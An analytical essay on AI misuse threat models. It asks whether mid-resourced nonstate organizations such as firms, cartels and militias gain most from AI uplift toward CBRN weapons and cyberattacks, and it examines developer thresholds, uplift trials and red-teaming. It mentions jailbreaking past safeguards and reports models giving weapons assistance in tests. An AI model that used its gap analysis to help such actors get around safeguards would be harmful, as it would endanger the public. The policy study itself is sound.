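# Firms, Cartels and Militias in AI Threat Models

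## Threat models, kinds of actor and AI uplift

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means the deliberate use of AI systems to do harm. The companies that build the most capable models pay special attention to its gravest forms: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with attacks on important computer systems. Published work on these dangers mostly focuses on either a lone individual with little training or a state weapons program. Between them is a middle tier of nonstate organizations that have industrial or logistical capacity but lack a state's weapons expertise. It includes firms, drug cartels, militias and rich sects, which may have money, staff, premises and supply chains. How much AI could add to their reach depends partly on the facts and partly on how one defines uplift.

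### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what means, by what general route and with what result. AI developers adopted the practice from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed how developers do it in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how a model could help bring it about. Or they may start with something a model does well and ask who could use it to cause harm. The Forum considers good threat modeling to combine both approaches and to draw on forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

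The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) breaks threat modeling for cyberattacks into steps. Analysts lay out the steps an attacker must complete, usually following an established scheme from computer security. They write down their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources the attack needs, the attacker's ability, and which intentions and weaknesses they are leaving out. They build specific scenarios from past disasters and expert opinion, each with a kind of actor, a route and an estimate of damage. Then they look for bottlenecks, where attackers now tend to get stuck, and ask whether a model would help attackers get past them. They add evidence from incident records on common targets and methods, link the scenarios to tests of the model's abilities, and update the analysis as attackers change their habits.

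Developers build threat models because older ways of estimating risk work poorly for general-purpose AI. Nuclear engineers can consult decades of data on component failures, but a general-purpose model has no single use to study, its successor may have abilities that no earlier model had, and the danger comes from people who adapt. Threat models help developers decide which abilities to test for, and they underlie the capability thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, Meta starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that involve state and nonstate actors of high and low skill, and identifies the abilities that would make each scenario possible.

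Much of what a threat model covers is dual use, meaning knowledge, goods or tools that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Attackers and the engineers who repair programs use the same skill to find flaws, so a developer cannot simply remove that skill from an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question about cyberattacks hampers defenders.

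The actor is often the vaguest part of a threat model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The coding company Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million worth of computing. Others wrote only "well-resourced" or "low skilled", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and how long the actor can keep going. Only the first two concern what people know. Middle-tier actors are distinctive because they rank low on those two and high on the other four, a combination that a label like "moderately resourced" hides.

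### Uplift

Some analysts attach numbers to a threat model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build risk from four quantities: the number of actors who might try, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate all four for a world without AI and then ask what a model changes. AI might tempt more people to try or let each of them try more often. Most of the debate, though, concerns the chance of success, and here the usual word is uplift: how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with the best other help available to it. For an actor with given resources,

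uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the best alternative).

Uplift is the difference between an actor's chance of success with a model and without it, holding the actor's other resources fixed, so it depends on the actor as well as the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 1%, an equipped company's from 20% to 40%, and a state program's from 90% to 92%. The uplift is then 0.9, 20 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

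On these figures the company gains most, but measuring uplift as a ratio reverses the order. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to the work of Murray and colleagues, defines uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. By that measure, the novice's chance has risen tenfold and the company's has doubled. The difference between the two chances is a better guide to expected harm, since a small increase in a tiny chance of success adds little expected damage. Across the attackers it modeled, the same study found no strong correlation between an attacker's capability and the ratio by which AI raised its chances. If that held generally, actors who started with better odds would gain more percentage points, at least until they came near certainty. For example, doubling a 0.1% chance adds 0.1 percentage points,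 while doubling a 20% chance adds 20. But the result comes from modeled cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or factory, and may not carry over to weapons that do.

The largest uplift per actor also does not always mean the largest danger. With the invented figures, a thousand novices making one attempt each would produce nine additional successes, compared with two from ten companies. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to weigh small gains spread over many novices against a large gain for one capable actor. The answer depends on how many of each there are and how much damage each can do, since an organization with premises and staff may be able to cause harm on a larger scale than an individual can.

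The formula's result also depends on what counts as the "best alternative", which developers define differently. In the Frontier Model Forum's account from June 2025, Anthropic compared its models with what was available in 2023, Amazon with other public research and tools, and Microsoft with current tools and information, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. If an open-weight model already brings the company in the example to 38%, a new model that brings it to 40% adds twenty points against the old baseline but only two against the current one. Updating the baseline is more realistic, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases, each harmless compared with the last, add up to a large one. For an organization with a payroll, the best alternative to a model may be a hired specialist rather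 than a search engine.

Even specialists use "uplift" in different senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers at RAND, a US research institute, apply the term to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute uses it only for harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper recommends stating every result as an effect on a named population doing a named task, compared with a named alternative. If a study tested only undergraduates, a finding that "the model gives no significant uplift" doesn't show whether the model would help a company.

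### Ladders and gates

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the same idea with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. To reach the gate, the actor needs a ladder, whose rungs include expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, personnel, access and tools.

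Almost every actor starts with some of the capabilities needed to cause a given harm, and these differ between states, criminal organizations, laboratories and trained experts. AI can add others by supplying information, writing code, translating, planning and helping to troubleshoot. Whether the actor can then cause the harm depends on what is still missing. A model can explain uranium enrichment to someone who owns no centrifuges, but that person is not meaningfully closer to a bomb. Similarly, a model can write propaganda for someone who has no audience, but the propaganda won't influence anyone.

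AI uplift can be nil for both the most and the least capable actors. AI adds nothing when it supplies a capability the actor already has, which is roughly the position of a mature state program. A novice is roughly in the position of getting help with one intermediate step while lacking the capabilities needed before and after it, so that help adds little. An actor between these extremes could have nearly everything that AI cannot provide and lack mainly what it can. CSIS makes a similar point about biology, noting that AI may strengthen the existing resources of a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider, while the novice remains far from capable.

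The picture of gates simplifies the formula above, because gates are either open or shut, while real projects have better or worse odds. It also treats expertise as something a model either can or cannot supply, but much expertise is harder to hand over than that. Tacit knowledge, such as the feel for when a procedure is going wrong, is gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the lack of it as a significant barrier for non-experts, though it also cites an analysis that considers the barrier overstated. A model may take only an afternoon to supply facts that a militia lacks, but it may help much less if the militia lacks ten years of laboratory experience.

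### How developers look for uplift

In red teaming, experts play the adversary to find out what a model would contribute. This can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for, but the results depend heavily on who the experts are and what resources they have. An uplift trial compares how people with and without a model perform on the same task. Developers report both kinds of test in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some cards describe the methods more fully than others, so *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what three of the most detailed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, included and left out.

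A trial's result depends heavily on the task it tests, because a model can help people plan laboratory work without helping them carry it out. CSIS cites a trial in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 people did the laboratory work itself, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

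The choice of actor matters as much. In the largest recent trial, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 people with little or no relevant training drew up attack plans for experts to grade. Some used one of Amazon's unreleased models and others used ordinary internet search. The study counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans made from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only radiological plans met that standard, and the model fell below the threshold in a repeat test after Amazon changed its training and filters. The imagined attacker was a lone man with $7,500 in three of the four scenarios and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one.

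Gupta and colleagues recruited nobody with more skill because, they argue, such people could plan an attack without AI, and safety policies mostly focus on people whom a model would newly enable. The argument is reasonable as far as skill goes, although it leaves out experts whom a model might make faster or more reliable. It also doesn't cover groups whose members know as little as these participants did but have a warehouse, a purchasing department and several million dollars.

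Developers have guessed who stands to gain most from AI. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as Zhang quotes it, expects the greatest uplift toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among "low to medium resourced actors". For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly skilled and well-resourced groups may get less immediate value from AI than beginners do, though such groups could still do great harm with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* places the advantage slightly above the novice level, among people with some university biology, who can therefore ask sharper questions and notice a bad answer. All three sort actors by money or skill, so they leave open whether AI help matters most to the middle tier, organizations that have plenty of money and capacity but little expertise.

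## Which organizations belong to the middle tier

Whether AI help matters most to the middle tier depends on which organizations are in it. Seven factors affect an organization's ability to carry out a weapons project or a major cyberattack: money, staff, premises, legal cover, control of territory, scientific expertise and freedom from state direction. Organizations are often strong in some of these and weak in others, so setting a requirement for each factor is clearer than ranking organizations on a single scale.

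### What the tier requires

| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Money | Enough to pay for about a year's work, roughly $1 million or more |
| Staff | About ten people or more whom the leaders can assign to the project |
| Premises | A workshop, laboratory, warehouse or transport network; for cyberattacks, computers and accounts |
| Scientific expertise | Less than a state weapons program has in the same field |
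| Freedom from state direction | The organization's own leaders choose its aims |
| Legal cover | Not required |
| Control of territory | Not required |

The figures for money and staff are rough. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how developers could protect their models from theft, describes a cybercrime syndicate's operation as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives a program with "millions of dollars available" as an example of a well-resourced team.

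An organization's money and people count only if someone can direct them toward the harmful project. A large bank has billions of dollars and thousands of employees, but its chief executive could not put fifty of them to work on a weapon without most of them asking questions. A sect leader with a hundredth of the money might be able to. When the concern is a large, lawful company, the relevant organization is usually a small group inside it, and the resources that count are the budget and equipment the group can use unnoticed.

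The middle tier has an upper limit on expertise, so an organization can employ scientists and still belong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes two teams that help locate this limit, one with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" and the other a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The tier includes organizations with no scientists and extends to about the level of the first team, well below the second.

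Legal cover and territory each give an organization time to work without interference. A registered company can explain why it is buying laboratory equipment, while a militia that controls a valley may not have to answer to anyone. An organization with neither can still belong to the tier if it hides well, but its risk of discovery grows each month the project lasts.

A middle-tier organization must be free from state direction, because a government can supply whatever a group lacks, including specialists, test sites and protection from the police. The group's own resources are then a poor guide to what it could achieve.

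### Hard cases

A militia that gets rifles, cash and training from a foreign government belongs to the middle tier if its own commanders decide what to do with them. International courts have drawn a similar line. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses unless it also had effective control of the operations in question. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a looser test of overall control, which still requires more than money and weapons. Both tests are about legal responsibility, so a militia could be independent under them while relying on its sponsor's scientists. A militia is outside the tier if its sponsor lends it weapons specialists or gives it a finished weapon, even if the militia picks the target.

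A state-owned firm counts as part of the state when it makes something on government orders. But if its managers sell the same goods to a private buyer for their own profit, without government direction, the firm belongs to the middle tier, provided that it employs no weapons specialists. A state arsenal does employ them, so it would fall outside the tier even if its managers were acting alone. The same firm can therefore be in the tier for one project and outside it for another, depending more on who ordered the project than on who owns the firm.

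A spyware vendor, a company that sells tools for breaking into phones and computers, may be as good at hacking as a state, which would put it outside the middle tier for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it has only money and programmers, and would need a laboratory to qualify for the tier.

Anthropic's 2025 security policy made an exception for unnamed actors of this kind. The policy aimed to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without safeguards. It did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or about ten nonstate actors that had "state-level resourcing or backing" and could build new attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

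That expectation may well have been right for the models of the time, but it doesn't mean that such companies have no use for AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes surveillance as one of its seven areas of harm. WDBO reported in September 2026 that spyware vendors were among the misusers.

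Only some small startups belong to the middle tier. Anthropic's current example of a well-resourced team, which has millions of dollars and "support from recent PhD's from top-tier international programs", would also describe many biotechnology startups. A startup with a laboratory, a dozen scientists and funding for a year or two belongs to the tier. It has excellent legal cover because it normally buys biological supplies, but its scientists' knowledge of biology does not amount to experience with weapons. Three founders with a registered name and a shared office count as individuals in a threat model, so they do not belong to the tier.

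The hardest case is a criminal network with no fixed structure, in which smugglers, forgers and money launderers work together on one deal and then separate. It may move more goods than a large firm, but nobody in it can order the others to spend a year on one project. It is better to treat the network as a market and look for any core group that can pay and direct people for months. That core can belong to the tier. The rest of the network still matters because organizations in the tier can buy transport, documents or stolen access from it.

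### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers make their own distinctions between actors, mostly in their capability thresholds. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each defined by the type of user and the type of weapon. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers more capable teams and novel weapons.

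The basic wording of CB-1 has hardly changed since March 2025, when Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3 and also applied it to radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's description of the user has changed more. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to invest "but no initial specialized expertise". That nearly describes the middle tier, although Anthropic did not say how much funding it meant. By contrast, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the users in this category as individuals or groups with "relatively modest resources".

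Other passages also suggest that Anthropic has many weak actors in mind. When it narrowed its security rules in May 2025, it explained that the danger at this level came from many users getting access to unguarded models, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. The company has since applied the label to people as well as models. Its August 2026 risk report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, found that many outside vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors". The word "even" implies that these are the least capable actors on Anthropic's scale.

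The upper threshold has changed much more. It began as CBRN-4 in version 2.1, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it in February. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, in version 3.3, and kept that wording in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

| Version | User | Help that counts | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, including faster work or much lower technical barriers | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
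| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Versions 3.3 and 3.4, May and July 2026 | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing a world-leading specialist across the whole project | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

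States were less central to the 2025 version than its wording suggests. Anthropic's working definition described a model that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state team. A private company could employ that entry-level team as easily as a government could.

Version 3.0 removed the reference to states, but Anthropic still seemed to have them in mind. Its risk report from the same month focused on "moderately well-resourced programs" and cited a US government report on arms control compliance as evidence that they exist. Anthropic said it would also consider smaller groups, including individuals, if models became capable enough to make the threat plausible. It did not separately address organizations between a small group and a secret state program.

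The May revision made the middle tier relevant. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was focusing on teams "realistic for real-world threat actors", and its example of a team with money and recent PhDs fits the upper part of the tier well. But the revision also narrowed the kind of help that counts. The model must now "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, and it must enable the team to take the project from designing a weapon to releasing it.

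Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) presents the new wording as a clarification of what the company always meant, and adds that its past arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, calling the new threshold strictly harder to reach. He doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters, and suspects that a well-funded state could succeed with second-rank virologists. In that case, a model might make an attack much more likely by removing several lesser barriers, without ever replacing a leading expert. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also treats the change as a revision that raises the threshold, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new tests with human participants afterward.

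The critics are right about the help a model must give, but "strictly harder" overstates the change, because the required damage fell from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to "comparable to or worse". Anthropic used the word "revises" in its public record of policy changes and said the purpose was to better track the threat it was concerned about.

For organizations that already have some expertise, the important change is that a model can no longer reach the upper threshold just by substantially accelerating an existing process, as it could in March 2025. Under the current wording, a model could halve the time a team of PhDs needs and remain below CB-2 if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist. The same Opus 4.8 card reports uncertainty about how much the model might speed up the work of people with existing expertise.

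A case from June 2026 suggests that the wording can matter in practice. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also covers Mythos 5, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under version 3.0, the test was significant help to such actors, so the only remaining question would have been whether the weapons would be novel and destructive enough.

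### Other developers and the ranking of attackers

OpenAI pairs users and goals in much the same way. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention. The two kinds of user differ only in skill, so an expert working alone falls in the same category as one who directs a company.

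Google DeepMind instead sorts actors by resources. Its threshold for these weapons applies to actors with low to medium resources, whether the weapon is known or novel. This arguably best fits the poorer half of the middle tier, since an organization with a few million dollars could reasonably count as medium-resourced. A cartel with hundreds of millions probably could not, even if it employed no scientists. Without a figure for "medium", outsiders cannot tell where the line falls.

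RAND's study ranks operations to steal an AI model on five levels. The lowest is one capable individual with several days and up to $1,000, and the second is an individual with several weeks and $10,000. The third level covers cybercrime syndicates, with about ten professionals and $1 million. The fourth covers leading state-backed groups, which RAND represents as a hundred people working for a year with $10 million and a state's resources. The top level is a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion.

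These figures are far more informative than a label like "well-resourced". Because RAND ranked operations, it also did not have to decide whether a loose network counts as an organization. But budget, staff and skill all rise together from one level to the next. An armed group with $10 million, a hundred people and no competent hackers has the budget of RAND's fourth level but less skill than its first. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report also pairs high skill with ample resources, although much of the middle tier has one without the other.

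RAND's ranking also matters because developers use it to decide how well to protect their models. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, which should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. The company's 2025 list of likely thieves named several middle-tier organizations, including organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations and corporate espionage teams. The weapons thresholds in the same document referred only to state programs and people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic did not describe anything like these middle-tier organizations as groups that might use a model until later.

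### Covered, split or left out

The current thresholds split the middle tier by what an organization wants to make. A militia with $5 million, thirty staff and a few science graduates resembles the team in CB-2 if it wants a novel weapon worse than COVID-19, although it has fewer scientists. If it wants a known chemical weapon, CB-2 does not apply, and the militia has far more money than the users Anthropic describes for CB-1. The same is true of a company with a dozen PhDs and the same aim. Most of the tier's plausible projects probably fall into this gap between the thresholds, since Anthropic considers novel weapons substantially harder to develop than known ones.

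CB-1 arguably covers these organizations anyway. Its wording limits the users' training but not their wealth, so a rich group whose members have undergraduate degrees fits. A model that can help a novice can presumably help a better-equipped group too, and safeguards that block dangerous answers apply to every ordinary customer. Anthropic has treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1, so they already have those safeguards.

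The argument is weaker for less capable models. A model that is of little use to a novice could still give an organization the few things it lacks, and a threshold based on novices would miss this. The February 2026 risk report lists several models with only baseline protections, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic judged that they could do little for attackers even with full access. Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan. Those who used Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. A two-day planning exercise on paper is weak evidence of what an organization with thirty employees could do in a year.

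Anthropic also bases the recommended strength of safeguards on the novelty of the weapon. For CB-1, which covers known weapons, it recommends that developers show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends safeguards that would hold against "well-resourced and -staffed" attackers only for CB-2, which covers novel weapons. The strength of safeguards should depend at least as much on who is trying to get past them. An organization seeking a known weapon can have several employees spend months on getting past the safeguards, but the recommended standard for known weapons assumes a much smaller effort.

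Another gap concerns the scale of attacks. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, and argues in the risk report that chemical attacks would probably have to be numerous to do catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. This argument is reasonable for individuals but less reassuring for organizations with premises, vehicles and staff, which are the nonstate actors best able to repeat or enlarge an attack. An organization that wants to terrorize a city or coerce a government may also not want a pandemic that would reach its own members.

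Anthropic has restricted its models somewhat more than its thresholds require. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still restricted access to the model's dual-use research biology capabilities because it was so advanced in that field. Those restrictions also apply to startups and front companies, unless they can pass as legitimate laboratories and obtain an exemption.

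## The argument that AI help matters most for this tier

The gap between Anthropic's two thresholds matters only if AI would make the organizations in it much more dangerous. The argument that it would, and that AI help matters more for the middle tier than for anyone else, has five premises:

1. These organizations already have the material means for a serious attack.
2. What they lack is expertise.
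3. AI can supply it.
4. Enough of them want to cause mass harm for the gain to matter.
5. Their gain adds more expected harm than the gain of individuals, who are more numerous, or of states, which are more capable.

The first three premises together are about uplift, and the last two are about how much harm that uplift leads to. The last two could be false even if the organizations would gain a great deal from AI. For example, a shipping company might gain more from AI than any lone attacker could and still pose no danger, because nobody in it wants to hurt anyone.

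### Money, equipment and persistence

Organizations in this tier have, by definition, some money, staff and premises, and a few have had far more than the minimum. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) cites estimates that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa's government spent about $30 million on its biological weapons program, and Iraq's spent about $80 million.

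An organization can have money and a warehouse and still lack a working program. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that much of the difficulty lies in making people, equipment and stages of work fit together over time. Export controls make this harder because a covert buyer has to take equipment from whatever sources it can find, and the pieces may not suit each other or the project. The buyer then needs more research to make them work, which exposes further gaps in its knowledge. If she is right, premise 1 is also partly a claim about expertise, because an organization has to know what to buy and how to combine it.

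However, an organization with money can pay people to continue and replace those who leave, and persistence seems to matter a lot. Righetti estimates that among individuals who put at least a month into such a project, only about 8% would still be working on it after a year. Yet in the median answers of the forecasters he surveyed, people willing to spend a year or more would account for 63% of the successes among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The 8% figure is a rough estimate that Righetti based on past plots and the survey, and checked against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

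Premises and staff can also affect how much damage an attack does. Righetti focuses on lone attackers but acknowledges that one kind of non-epidemic attack could kill as many people as a pandemic. Such an attack would require industrial-scale production, which he thinks is plausible only for groups with moderate resources.

### Hired expertise

An organization can hire a scientist, which leaves less for an AI model to add. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has argued that people with scientific training do not need AI to produce known pathogens and toxins. Violent groups also attract educated people. Peter Bergen of the think tank New America reviewed the history of terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction for CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal. He describes a study he co-wrote of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university,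 and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject.

Most of that education was not very relevant to these weapons, since the most popular subject was engineering. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarizes the University of Maryland START consortium's records of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, and concludes that nonstate attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The direct evidence is thin, because START does not know the education of 393 of the 541 attackers it has identified. But rich groups have also achieved little. According to Bergen, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons remained fairly crude.

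Hiring scientists also carries risks. A scientist who gets a strange job offer can refuse it or call the police, and one who accepts can inform on the group later. An AI developer can also watch for misuse of its model, but not if the group runs an open-weight model itself.

Righetti still suspects that AI helps groups less. He reasons that help makes the most difference to attackers who would otherwise fail, and that moderately resourced groups can plausibly already make a pandemic pathogen. One assessment he cites gave novices a 0–5% chance of success, "somewhat capable groups" 40–50%, and highly skilled individuals 55–75%.

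These figures support Righetti's conclusion less than he suggests. A group that fails at least half the time still has plenty to gain. His definition of a somewhat capable group allows it up to tens of relevant PhDs, so an organization with no scientists would presumably start with much worse odds. The groups also scored lower than skilled individuals, so whoever made those estimates apparently thought that money and staff could not make up for a lack of skill, which is premise 2.

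### Whether skill can pass through text

The third premise is the most disputed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and other skeptics attribute the poor record of weapons programs largely to missing tacit knowledge. In her account, written instructions capture only part of what a program needs to know. Individuals build up skills over years, some of them without realizing it. Teams develop communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organization's work habits can help people learn from each other or prevent it.

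Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a Soviet institute in Russia that designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. If a state facility with good instructions had this much trouble, a militia with a chatbot should expect more. She argues that AI-generated advice has the same limits as any other text. Beginners cannot tell whether it is right, and experts, who are better able to judge, still have to test it in the laboratory.

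Kathleen Vogel, another skeptic, studies how governments assess these threats. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel 2013) uses Soviet, Iraqi and laboratory cases to show how social factors, from the laboratory to national politics, have shaped American assessments of biological weapons since the 1990s. Vogel's more recent *AI and bio threat assessments* criticizes the field for concentrating on the AI technology itself. For the middle tier, this suggests asking what a particular group could do with a model, as well as what the model can explain.

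In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that language models can put into words what people need to succeed at a technical project, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that these could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly expects language models to help people substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

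The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. The Soviet plant's staff had instructions but no assistant that could answer questions at every step, so their difficulties do not show how they would have done with one. Brent and McKelvey show that models can give accurate guidance, but not that people can follow it successfully. The Norwegian case is a single success with a conventional explosive. The laboratory trial with 153 participants, where AI made no significant difference, is closer to the disputed question. It favors the skeptics, though an organization could keep its staff practicing for much longer than a trial lasts.

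Findings about the models themselves go out of date quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. By July 2026 the evidence had changed. Bergen cites a test in which the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that was not publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack.

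If the skeptics are right that skill comes mostly from long practice alongside other people, AI would help everyone less, but the middle tier might still gain more than individuals. An organization can have several people spend a year learning together by trial and error, with a model to help when they get stuck. A lone novice can manage only some of this. However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that most covert programs start with little or no relevant expertise and, to avoid detection, organize their work in ways that hinder learning. A model could answer some of the questions that secrecy stops people from asking their colleagues, but it could not supply knowledge that another part of the team had never written down.

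### Who would want mass harm

Mass killing would ruin the aims of most organizations. Firms want profits, cartels want customers, and militias generally want to survive and to govern a population. Righetti notes that even al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person, which are less likely to reach a group's own supporters.

Even groups that want many deaths usually have simpler ways to cause them. Bergen points out that the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people without training from a terrorist group. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five, although the FBI concluded that the sender was a biological weapons researcher for the US government. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 of the plots in START's records, and in 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack.

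START keeps one database of incidents with a possible ideological motive and another of purely criminal ones. The criminal database is a prototype and covers a much shorter period. Both rely on public sources, so they miss plots that nobody reported.

| Binder's figures | Ideological | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2024 | Mainly 2014–2023 |
| Events, including plots | 593 | 71 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 48 |
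| Share of events due to individuals | 14.2% | 87.3% |
| Share of events due to organizations | 64.4% (formal groups) | 7.0% (a single group) |
| Known deaths | 546 | 64 |
| Known injuries | 5,845 | 3,180 |

Formal groups were behind most of the ideological events, but this gives premise 4 less support than it first seems to, because a few prolific groups account for much of the total. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State produced the main surges in attacks, and the Chinese government attributed 22 events in 1998 alone to one group. The number of organizations that have tried is therefore far smaller than the number of events.

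The harm has also been small compared with AI developers' thresholds. The ideological events caused about 16 known deaths a year, or roughly two per attack or attempt, although the true total is probably higher. More than three quarters of the events involved chemicals. Binder describes sophisticated biological efforts as extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access. Ideological events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and no year after 2017 had more than ten. Data collection ended in June 2024, so the figures provide almost no evidence about the effect of the latest models.

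A low base rate may reflect how hard these weapons are to make more than how few people want them. Righetti reports that difficulty is the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism, partly because it discourages people from trying. If that is right, AI could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. Bergen also thinks the past may be a poor guide. He considers the current concern more credible than the fears that followed the September 11 attacks because it comes from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians. This is a weak reason, since someone can know a model's abilities without knowing how many groups would use it for mass murder. He also cites a study in which 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction.

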